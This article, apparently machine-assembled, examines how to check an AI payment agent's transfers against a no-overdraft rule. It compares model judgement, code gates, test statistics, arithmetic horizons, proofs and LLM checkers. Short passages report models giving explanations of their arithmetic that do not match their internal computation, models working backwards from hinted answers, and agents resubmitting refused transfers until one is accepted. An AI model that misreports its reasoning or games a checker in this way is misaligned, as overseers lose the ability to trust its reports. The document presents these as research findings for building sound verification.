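# Checking an AI agent's transfers against a balance: model judgement, runtime checks and proof

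## The balance rule and four kinds of assurance about it

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software, so that the text it generates can trigger actions such as making a payment, making a booking or changing a file. The model does this through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as transfer(account, amount), that ordinary software executes. Before execution, a tool call is only a candidate action, and a check can still stop it.

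The rule that an account must not fall below zero is simple, which makes payments a good case for studying such checks. A developer can check the rule in several ways, from asking a language model to proving a theorem about the payment software, and the results support quite different conclusions.

### One account and its rule

Take an account that holds 100.00 dollars, at a bank that charges 2.00 dollars for each outgoing transfer. The software stores whole cents, so the balance B is 10,000 and the fee f is 200. The state of a system means the recorded facts that an action can change, and here the state is the single number B. A transfer of x cents replaces B with a new balance B′:

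B′ = B − x − f

The bank wants B ≥ 0 at all times. A property that must hold in every state the system can reach is an invariant. To keep it true, the software needs something it can test before each transfer, and that is the precondition:

x > 0 and x + f ≤ B

With 100.00 dollars in the account, the largest transfer that meets the precondition is 98.00, which leaves zero after the 2.00 fee. A check that ignored the fee would allow a transfer of 99.00 and leave the account at −1.00.

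The condition x > 0 rules out negative transfers. A "transfer" of −50.00 dollars satisfies x + f ≤ B and raises the payer's balance to 148.00, with the extra money presumably taken from the recipient. The invariant still holds because it concerns only one account, so the precondition is needed to prevent this theft.

Small differences in the rule's wording can change which transfers it allows. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, a guide for Ethereum developers, gives a typical safety rule that a sender's balance must never be lower than the amount to be sent. (Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money.) Using that rule for the account above would allow the 99.00 transfer.

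### Four claims about the same transfer

Suppose the model proposes to send 99.00 dollars, and the developer assures a customer that "the agent checks the balance first". That could mean any of the following:

- A language model read the balance, the fee and the amount, and answered that the transfer would overdraw the account.
- Code added 9,900 and 200, compared the sum with 10,000 and found it larger.
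- A team ran the checker on many sample transfers, counted its mistakes, and concluded that its error rate on transfers of that sort is probably below some figure.
- Someone proved that no amount, in any state the system can reach, passes the check and leaves the balance negative.

The model's answer is a judgement about one case. It is usually right, and for many rules, such as one against rude emails, nothing better is available. Code is better when a definite fact settles the matter. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a test of AI agents on realistic tasks, scored their behaviour both with an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether a rule was met) and with code that inspected the environment. The two rarely disagreed, but when they did, the judge had rated a task safe and the code had found an unsafe change, such as a leaked document.

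For the 99.00 transfer, the comparison in code is enough. The total of 10,100 exceeds the balance of 10,000, and a theorem would add nothing. Formal verification means showing mathematically that a program meets a specification, a formal statement of the rule. It is worth the effort for three further claims: that x + f ≤ B is the right comparison, that the software applies it on every path by which money can leave, and that every transfer that passes it keeps the balance at or above zero.

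### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose a team draws 10,000 transfers at random, asks the model about each, and finds no mistakes. If the model's true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of finding no mistakes in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher error rate would produce a run with no mistakes less than 5% of the time, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 tests.

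This rule has been used in medicine for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when reading about operations with no complications. They credited the formula to Hanley and recommended it for n above 30.

After 10,000 tests without an error, the limit on the error rate is 0.03%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives expected failures as the number of requests times the failure probability, so a million transfers at that rate would bring 300 errors. The true number may be far lower, perhaps zero, but the tests cannot show whether it is.

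Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) that "zero is not a rate". They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write secure rather than leaky comparisons of two secret tokens. Two thousand samples each from the original and retrained models typically showed no failures, which left open whether the training had helped. Settling that by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand samples. The number of samples needed rises in inverse proportion to the failure rate, so the team would need three million tests without an error to lower the limit on the balance checker's error rate to one in a million.

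Reichherzer and colleagues found a method that takes less testing for models whose internal probabilities can be inspected. They shift those probabilities until failures become common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back to the original probabilities. Of 41 such estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method is useful, but it still gives only a failure rate.

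The overall error rate also combines two mistakes that are not equally serious. Refusing a valid transfer of 50.00 dollars annoys a customer, but approving a transfer of 99.00 dollars is a false acceptance, which breaks the rule. If only one test transfer in a hundred exceeded the balance, the 10,000 tests included about 100 opportunities for a false acceptance. The 95% upper limit on how often the model approves a requested overdraft is then 3/100, or 3%, compared with 0.03% for the overall error rate.

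Test results also depend on how the tests are marked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm whenever they report none. For the balance rule, the thorough method is to compute x + f ≤ B in code for every test case. But a team that has this code doesn't need the model's judgement on this rule.

### Many calls, and hostile ones

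Even with a small error rate, the chance of at least one error grows quickly with use. If each call goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in N calls is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 0.03%, that chance is 26% after 1,000 calls, passes 50% at about 2,300, and reaches 95% after 10,000. If errors come in clusters, the chance may be lower, though the expected number of errors stays the same.

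Requests also differ in how likely they are to cause a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore give each request its own failure probability and multiply the chances of success across all requests. They found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest failure probabilities, which a small test set is likely to miss. Their method forecasts these high probabilities from a small sample. When they used 900 sampled requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

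That forecast, like the 3/n limit, assumes that test and live requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse experiments to adversaries who do not adapt, because an adversary who does adapt breaks this assumption. Suppose a checker gives the right answer for every amount from 0.01 to 1,000.00 dollars except 731.19, which it approves whatever the balance. There are 100,000 such amounts, so 10,000 random draws miss the bad one about 90% of the time. If they do, the team reports no errors and a limit of 0.03%, which is correct for random amounts. But an adversary who discovers the bad amount can open a series of accounts with 100.00 dollars in each and request 731.19 dollars from every one, and the checker will wrongly approve every request.

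The single bad amount is made up, but gaps like it are a practical worry with language models. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) warns that sampled problems may miss gaps in a model's capability. More random tests would make the team more likely to find the gap, but would not give them a limit that holds against someone who is looking for that gap.

### Every amount and every reachable state

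A proof has no distribution in it. Write B₀ for the starting balance of 10,000, and let each transfer xᵢ turn Bᵢ₋₁ into Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ − f. The claim to prove is then:

for every k and all amounts x₁, …, xₖ: if xᵢ > 0 and xᵢ + f ≤ Bᵢ₋₁ at each step i, then Bₖ ≥ 0

The claim covers every reachable state, meaning every state that some sequence of permitted actions can lead to from the start. If transfers are the only permitted actions, a sequence can contain at most 49 of them, because each takes at least 2.01 dollars out of 100.00 dollars. If deposits are also permitted, sequences have no maximum length, so nobody can finish checking them one by one.

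Induction gets around this. The proof needs only two facts:

- B₀ ≥ 0
- for all B and x: if B ≥ 0, x > 0 and x + f ≤ B, then B − x − f ≥ 0

The first line holds because the starting balance is 10,000. The second holds because subtracting x + f from both sides of x + f ≤ B gives 0 ≤ B − (x + f). Since the starting state is good and no permitted transfer leads from a good state to a bad one, every reachable state is good, however many transfers are made.

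An inductive invariant is a property that is true at the start and that every action preserves. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) calls these two conditions initiation and consecution. It adds a third, safety, which requires the inductive property to imply the rule one cares about when the two differ. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) writes the three conditions as Init ⇒ Ind, Ind ∧ Next ⇒ Ind′ and Ind ⇒ Safe, where Next describes the possible steps and the prime marks the state after a step.

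The third condition is there because a rule can be true in every reachable state and still fail the induction. Ethereum's *SMT Backend*, a manual page for the verification tool Act, gives an example. A counter starts at 0 and can go to 1 and then to 2. Another action would change 7 to 100, but the counter never reaches 7. The rule that the counter stays below 9 is therefore true, but the proof fails because 7 satisfies the rule and the step from 7 to 100 breaks it. Proving the stronger rule that the counter stays below 7 fixes this. The balance rule doesn't need to be strengthened as long as each transfer checks the balance and subtracts from it in a single step.

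"Every action" includes actions other than transfers. If the bank also takes a monthly charge of $5.00 without checking the balance, an account holding $3.00 goes to −$2.00, even though the theorem about transfers is still true. Certora's Prover, which verifies smart contracts, checks an invariant when a contract is created and again after each method that can change its state. Users can tell the tool to skip a method, but the documentation calls this unsound because the tool may then report the invariant as verified although the contract can still violate it.

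### Solvers, proof assistants and gates

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. Microsoft Research's *Z3* is one example. A solver proves a rule by searching for a violation and showing that none exists.

For the account, the solver checks whether there are whole numbers B and x with B ≥ 0, x > 0, x + 200 ≤ B and B − x − 200 < 0. No such numbers exist, so it returns "unsatisfiable", a result that holds for every balance and amount. If the developer forgets the fee and writes x ≤ B, the solver returns a counterexample, such as B = 10,000 and x = 9,900.

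Solvers can find counterexamples that a tester would be unlikely to think of. The Act manual describes a currency exchange that holds two reserves, whose product must never fall. If the reserves are 1 and 1,000,000 and a trader pays in 2 units, the reserves become 3 and 333,333, and the product drops to 999,999 because the division rounds down. The running account avoids this problem because it only adds and subtracts whole cents. The manual also warns that solvers may fail to prove properties that depend heavily on multiplying or dividing unknowns.

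A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In Lean, one of the best known, a small component called the kernel does the checking, so readers don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof, but they do have to understand the theorem. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, describes how an AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data. De Moura claims this "for every possible input" on one slide, but the theorem on a later slide applies only to data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. The discrepancy is minor, but Lean checked only the theorem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, likewise separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and lists human error in the statement among the risks that remain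 after its strictest procedure.

A gate is software between the model and its tools that allows or blocks each candidate action. It relies on trusted facts, which are inputs it takes as true, such as the current balance. It protects the account only if every route to a payment passes through it, a condition called complete mediation. Its check is sound if it never allows an action that breaks the specification, although a sound check may also block transfers that meet the specification.

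## Testing a model's arithmetic on every input up to a size

Random tests can miss a single bad amount, such as the $731.19 in the example above. Testing every input up to some size will find any error in that range. This is feasible for language models when the numbers are small, and their first errors appear at surprisingly small sizes.

### The zero-error horizon

Ryoma Sato of Japan's National Institute of Informatics ran tests of this kind in January 2026 for *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*. Each test fixes the model, the type of problem and the exact prompt. It also fixes greedy decoding, which means that the model always outputs the most probable next token (a token is a word or a piece of a word or number), so that the same prompt should always get the same answer. Write Tₙ for the set of all problems of size at most n, and C for the set of problems that the model answers correctly.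 The zero-error horizon is then

max { n : Tₙ ⊆ C }

The model is right on every problem up to the horizon and wrong on at least one problem of the next size. Size means the larger of the two factors for multiplication, the length for a string of characters, and the number of points for a graph.

Sato measured four horizons for GPT-5.2, in the version that OpenAI dated 11 December 2025:

| Task | Horizon | A problem it failed at the next size | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
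|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two whole numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of 1s odd (1) or even (0)? | 4 | 11000 | 0 | 1 |
| Are the brackets balanced? | 10 | a string of 11 brackets | no | yes |
| Fewest colours for a graph, so that no two linked points match | 4 | five points, four links | 2 | 3 |

The bracket failure is odd because no string of 11 brackets can be balanced, whatever order they come in.

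A horizon of 126 means that GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. Since the test covered every product in that range, the error rate there is zero for that prompt. If the products had been a random sample from a larger set, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on that set's error rate at about 0.02%. The horizon for odd and even is based on far fewer cases, since there are only 30 strings of 0s and 1s with up to four characters.

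The wrong product was too small by exactly 100. The same error on 9,900 + 200 would give 10,000 instead of 10,100, which is enough to make the transfer of 99.00 dollars appear to fit the balance when it breaks the balance rule. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 makes that mistake, and addition is easier than multiplication.

### High accuracy with a low horizon

Sato also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The accuracy figures below cover all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The last column gives the lowest and highest horizons that Sato measured across five wordings of the question.

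| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | Horizon, first prompt | Horizon, all five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 10–20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 21–22 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 | 26–43 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 40–45 |

The largest model made 141 errors in 9,801 products, the first at size 43. The 32-billion model made 140 errors, but the first came at size 34. The 3-billion model is more accurate than the 1.5-billion one but makes its first error at a smaller size. Accuracy also depends on the range the tester picks. Up to 22 × 22, the 7-billion and 72-billion models both score 100%.

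The horizon has its own weakness, because a single error determines it. A model whose only error is at size 10 gets a horizon of 9. Sato accepts this instability in exchange for an alarm that reacts to any failure. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how common errors are beyond it, and GPT-5.2 may well get nearly all three-digit products right.

The prompts matter more for the balance rule. The five wordings were all harmless, such as "You are a calculator" or a request for only the numerical answer, yet they moved the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon from 26 to as high as 43. The 3-billion-parameter model was right on everything up to size 15 with the first prompt, but made an error at size 13 with the calculator prompt. Sato suggests measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result in critical applications. This is sensible, but it covers only the prompts tested, and a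 payment agent's prompt includes whatever the customer has typed.

### Comparing two numbers

The balance rule needs only one addition and one comparison, so horizons for multiplication probably make a model look worse at this job than it is. The results for GPT-5.2 are also out of date, since OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* now directs developers to two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-5.2 probably answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives "none" as the default reasoning effort, and the prompts Sato printed don't change the setting. Even with reasoning switched on, though, GPT-5.2 in the web version still often wrongly judged the 11 brackets to be balanced.

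In a footnote to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) report that models compared two numbers with 100% accuracy when both were in the same notation. Their main experiment mixed the notations, asking, for example, whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering, got 94.2% of these questions right. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Two of them nearly always chose the second number, whatever the values were.

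The small models failed even though they contained the right answer. Yuchi and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to read the result of the comparison from each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier was right 98.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 70.0%. Further training on the task raised the average score of the seven models from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when it also rewarded a clear internal comparison.

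*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found a similar gap when models compared two entities on a numerical attribute. The models often chose the wrong entity even when comparing their own figures would have given the right answer. A payment agent could likewise repeat the balance and the amount correctly and still misjudge whether the balance covers the transfer.

How well these results apply to payments depends on how the numbers are written in the prompt. If both are in whole cents, the 100% result is the relevant one, though it comes from a sample of pairs, not from every pair. If a customer writes "1.2k" or "ninety-nine dollars", the mixed-notation results are a closer match. Yuchi and colleagues left out units such as dollars and cents.

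Ni tested more recent models for Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey that includes new measurements.

Its test set covers basic tasks such as addition, rounding and comparison in several number formats. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer 76.6% of the time on shorter numbers and 40.2% on longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.2% and 50.0%, and Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 92.5% and 63.4%. High reasoning raised Gemini 3's score on longer numbers to 85.0%, but lowered its score on shorter ones to 86.4% and used 21 times as many tokens.

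These are averages over many tasks, some of them much harder than checking a balance. Every model did better on the group of tasks that includes comparison than on the arithmetic group, by about 19 percentage points on average for shorter numbers. Ni also discusses a well-known error in which models claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and attributes it to how they split numbers into tokens, which can lead them to compare 11 with 9. Using whole cents avoids this source of error, since the two amounts become 911 and 990.

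The survey's results call for some caution. Its reference list still contains a note to verify one of the entries. Claude Opus 4.6 also scores higher on a set of word problems with an added clause (85.5%) than on the original set (75.7%), which suggests that something other than arithmetic affected the scores. The survey does support the modest conclusion that models newer than GPT-5.2 still made errors in basic number work in 2026, but it doesn't give any model's zero-error horizon for the balance rule.

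### A trillion pairs

Measuring that horizon would be simple in principle. The size of an input is the larger of the balance and the amount, in cents. To cover accounts and transfers up to 10,000 dollars, the team needs a horizon of 1,000,000. About a million possible balances and a million possible amounts make about 10¹² pairs.

The fastest method Sato timed checked 9,801 products on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 11.2 seconds, using one consumer graphics card. At that speed, 10¹² pairs would take about 36 years. OpenAI lists GPT-5.2 at 1.75 dollars per million input tokens and 14 dollars per million output tokens. With 50 tokens in each question and one in each answer, testing all 10¹² pairs would cost about 100 million dollars, or less with the discount for repeated text.

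A large company could pay for that, and could finish in a day by spreading the 36 years of work over 13,000 cards. But this would test only one prompt with one fee. If the fee can be any whole number of cents from zero to 5.00 dollars, there are 501 possible fees, and testing them all would take one card about 18,000 years. If the prompt also includes a message from the customer, the number of cases has no practical limit.

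For each balance, a tester checking ordinary code would try only the largest amount that should pass and the smallest that should fail, which are 98.00 and 98.01 dollars for the example account. This shortcut takes two million tests instead of a trillion, or about 38 minutes on the same card. It works if, for a given balance, the checker never approves an amount larger than one it refuses. The code x + f ≤ B clearly behaves this way, but a language model may not. GPT-4.1's errors in the mixed-notation test were most frequent when the two numbers were close, but Yuchi and colleagues found some at every ratio. To justify the shortcut, the team would have to know how the model reaches its answer.

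### How a model adds

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced the internal steps the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to add two numbers without writing out any working. For 36 + 59, they found pathways that run in parallel. One approximates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the results to get 95.

This can work because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate of "88 to 97" and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. But if the estimate were ten too low, the answer would be 85, which has the right last digit but is too small.

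Sato found many errors of this form in Qwen's multiplication. Of the 72-billion-parameter model's 141 wrong products, 90% were off by a multiple of ten no larger than 100, compared with 58% for the smallest model. Sato thinks this suggests that larger models use something like long multiplication and make mistakes when they carry. But combining a poor estimate with a correct last digit would produce the same kind of error, so we can't tell from the errors alone which method the model used.

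Other models may add in yet another way. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that language models represent numbers as points on a helix. The researchers found this structure in three architectures. One of the models, GPT-J, got 80.5% of two-digit sums right.

When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own, and so ended up with two unrelated skills. A payment agent that reports "I added the fee and compared the total with the balance" may likewise have done something else, so its report is not evidence of how it checked the transfer.

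Written reasoning can be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use each written step in the next one. Anthropic found that when Claude computed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones. But when it had to compute the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the hinted answer. A customer who writes "I've already checked, there's enough in the account" gives the model a similar hint, though Anthropic tested only mathematics problems.

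Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. The method is also slow to use. Anthropic estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

### Proofs about a network's weights

A trained network is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of calculations on them. So in principle we can prove a theorem about its output, as with any other program. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for very small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

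Each of their networks receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average they got 99.92% of inputs right. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the average network gets roughly 13,000 wrong.

Each proof gives a lower bound on one network's accuracy, with all inputs equally likely. It has two parts. The first is a general argument that a program, given the weights of any network of this design, outputs a number no higher than that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on the weights of the network being tested. If the program outputs 0.95, the network is right on at least 95% of inputs. The length of the proof is, in effect, the amount of calculation in the second part.

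The most direct proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives its exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. The team had enough compute to do this only for lists of up to four numbers.

Shortening the proof required working out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these networks, attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, and the network then copies whichever number gets the most attention. With inputs 10, 20, 30 and 40, nearly all the attention goes to 40. With 41, 41, 41 and 42, the 42 gets only slightly more than the three 41s together, so close numbers are the hard case here too.

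Gross and colleagues used part of this explanation to prove that a network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, each made from at most three different numbers in the original. The program then has far fewer cases to check and needs about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than the direct proof. The average bound is 95.3%.

Replacing parts of the network with simpler approximations made the proofs shorter still. A proof that ignores the details of a part has to assume the worst case for that part. At about 2²¹ operations, the best bound in this group was 70.2%, and it fell to 34.9% without one mathematical trick. Some of the short proofs gave bounds close to zero, which are true but useless.

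These worst-case assumptions are also the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together, each of which is close to a much simpler matrix. A proof that substitutes the simpler matrices one by one has to allow for the small errors adding up in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the bound trivial. Their networks have a single layer. With dozens of layers, each could magnify the allowance from the one before, and they suspect that the fact that the real errors don't build up often has no short explanation.

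A high bound on accuracy is also not enough for the balance rule. A proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% still allows almost 800,000 wrong answers out of 16.8 million, and an adversary needs only one. If there are N possible inputs, accuracy can only be a multiple of 1/N, so a bound above 1 − 1/N rules out every error. For the small networks, the bound would have to exceed 99.999994%. No such proof is possible for the average network, because it makes errors.

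*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work using the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It presents the proofs as a way to grade explanations of how a network works, because a more faithful explanation supports a tighter bound. This is useful, but it is a different purpose from certifying a product. Gross and colleagues left larger networks, and standard components that theirs lacked, to future work. There seems to be no such proof for a language model as large as those that companies use in agents.

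### What such a proof would have to fix

Suppose that someone did find a way to prove theorems about large models. A theorem that a deployed model never approves an overdraft would still need to specify everything that can change the answer:

- The exact weights. Retraining the model changes them, and so does compressing it to run more cheaply. A theorem about one version doesn't apply to the next, even if the provider keeps the same product name.
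- The prompt. If it consists of fixed text with two blanks for numbers, the theorem can cover every way of filling the blanks. If it also includes a customer's message or the results of earlier tool calls, the theorem has to cover every text that could appear there.
- The length and format of the numbers. A result for amounts up to six digits says nothing about seven, and "9900", "9,900" and "99.00" are different inputs to the network.
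- The numerics. Computers round when they calculate with fractions, so the order of operations can affect the result. Sato's fastest method used a different order from the standard one and could change the outcome in fewer than 1% of cases, which is why Sato advises using the same calculations in testing and in production.
- The decoding. Greedy decoding gives one answer to each prompt. With ordinary random sampling every possible token has some chance of appearing, so a claim that the model never outputs "approve" would simply be false. If the model reasons first, the proof also has to deal with the text it generates on the way, which averaged about 6,000 tokens per question for Gemini 3 in Ni's test.

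For comparison, the proof for x + f ≤ B in the previous section took two lines and covered every balance and amount.

### Giving the model a calculator

For the arithmetic alone, a language model doesn't need to work out the answer itself, because it can call a calculator. Ni recommends that developers in finance have the model write code and let an interpreter run it, and Sato notes that a model with a calculator may have an infinite horizon for multiplication.

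A model that may call a calculator still decides whether to call it. Sato points out that a model may do small sums without the tool and get them wrong. It may also skip the call to save time or space in a long task. Even when it calls the calculator, it can make a mistake in using the result.

The model also chooses what to calculate. Ni observes that a tool takes over the calculation but leaves the model to extract the right quantities, keep track of units and set up the right formula. Suppose the customer asks to send 99.00 dollars and the model uses the calculator to check whether 9,900 ≤ 10,000. The calculator correctly returns true, and the model approves an overdraft because it left out the fee. Miscopying the balance as 100,000 or using the balance from an earlier message would have the same effect.

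A developer can remove these choices by adding a gate that reads the balance and the fee from the bank's records and checks every transfer, even if the model has not asked for a calculation.

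## Using a model as the checker

Instead of writing that gate in code, a developer could ask a second model to check each transfer, or ask the same model again in a fresh conversation. Under the balance rule, checking a transfer is no easier than deciding on it, because both take the same addition and comparison. A model checker is more attractive for the many problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, colouring a map so that no neighbours match can take many attempts, but checking a finished map only takes a look at each border.

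Even a model that calculates well may be a poor checker, through false acceptances or through false alarms over good transfers.

### Company accounts with one wrong figure

In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) asked models whether company accounts were numerically consistent. The accounts came from annual reports that 43 S&P 500 companies filed with the US securities regulator. Each company's accounts include a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, whose figures have to agree. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash on the cash flow statement must match the cash on the balance sheet.

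To make a faulty set, Panda changed a single figure, usually by 0.5% to 20%. The models received 108 sets, but in three of them the changed figure didn't appear in the text, so no reader could have found the error. Excluding those three leaves 105 sets, 43 clean and 62 with an error. Every model got the same checklist of relationships to check and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. Fourteen runs finished. A fifteenth, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 40 of its 108 calls to technical failures.

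| Checker | Errors caught, of 62 | Clean sets flagged, of 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based code | 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5 (each) | 62 | 43 |

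Nine of the fourteen runs flagged 95% to 100% of the clean accounts. Seven of those flagged everything, which a program could do without reading the accounts. Those seven were still 59% accurate, because 59% of the sets contained an error. If a checker that flags everything had to approve payments, it would block every overdraft, but also every valid payment.

Arithmetic was not the main problem. One of the seven was GPT-5.2, the model with a zero-error horizon of 126 for multiplication. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms and found that 39 of them pointed to differences between figures that were real but were not errors. In Cisco's accounts, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get 18.2 billion dollars, then reported an error because the accounts gave current assets of 35.0 billion. The other 16.8 billion was in items that the simplified accounts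 left out, so a calculator would only have confirmed the difference.

The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, since its checklist included simplified subtotals. Panda wrote another version with a warning about missing items but did not compare the models using it. The false alarm rates therefore apply only to this prompt, and a better one might lower them a lot.

Claude Sonnet 4 got everything right, partly because of a flaw in the test. Raising 532 million dollars by 0.5% gives 534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Sonnet 4 caught 49 of the 62 errors (79.0%) and again raised no false alarms. Because the test had only 43 clean sets, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. Two later models from the same company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every clean set, so a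 team that upgrades its checker has to test it again.

The rule-based verifier is ordinary code that tests 15 relationships between the figures. It caught all 24 errors that broke a link between two statements, but only 8 of the other 38, because most of those broke relationships it didn't test. Where it had a rule, it caught small errors as easily as large ones. When Panda tried 30 relationships, the code caught every error but also flagged every clean set, because some of the new rules relied on items missing from the data.

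With company accounts, a good model can therefore add something to code by allowing for what is missing. It can't add this to the balance check, because the rule relates only three numbers and the bank has all three.

### Two experiments with GPT-4

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), from Arizona State University, had already compared language models as checkers with sound checkers when GPT-4 was the leading model. The study used Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a plan is a list of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and GPT-4 with a second prompt checked it and sent back criticism, until the checker accepted a plan or 15 rounds had passed. VAL, a conventional program that follows a plan move by move, then determined whether the plan was valid.

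With a model as the checker, 55 of the 100 final plans were valid. The model accepted 54 of those, but it also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans. When VAL did the checking inside the loop, 88 of the 100 final plans were valid. A single prompt with no checking produced 40 valid plans.

The checker accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans, a false acceptance rate of 84%, probably partly because the loop stops as soon as the checker accepts a plan. It therefore tends to end on bad plans that the checker misses. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 as a checker on 500 Blocksworld plans. It accepted 64 of the 345 invalid ones, or 19%. If each bad plan had an independent 19% chance of acceptance, the checker would accept at least one of 15 bad plans about 95% of the time. An agent that is allowed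 to reword and resubmit a refused transfer also gets repeated chances to have a bad one accepted.

Stechly and colleagues also tested an arithmetic task, the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with the basic operations to make 24. GPT-4 solved 5 of 100 puzzles with a single prompt and 3 when it acted as its own critic. It solved 36 with a sound critic, a mathematics library that evaluates the proposed expression, or 38 if the critic also reported the expression's value. Much of the gain came from having more guesses. When the team sent the same prompt up to 25 times, with no criticism, and used the library to pick out any correct answer, GPT-4 solved 42.

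GPT-4's verdicts in this game were 87% accurate. It accepted 320 of 3,071 wrong expressions (10.4%) and rejected 213 of 1,029 right ones (20.7%). But GPT-4's first attempt was wrong 95 times out of 100. At these rates, the checker would accept about 10 of the 95 wrong answers and 4 of the 5 right ones, so most of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct expression after computing its value correctly. Among expressions that equal 24, it calculated the value as 24 for 81.6% but labelled only 79.1% as correct.

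### Self-checking in 2026

Newer models still have trouble checking their own work. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The models flagged 68.3% of their wrong answers and left 66.9% of their right answers unflagged. When they revised the flagged answers, they made 10.9% of the originally right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones.

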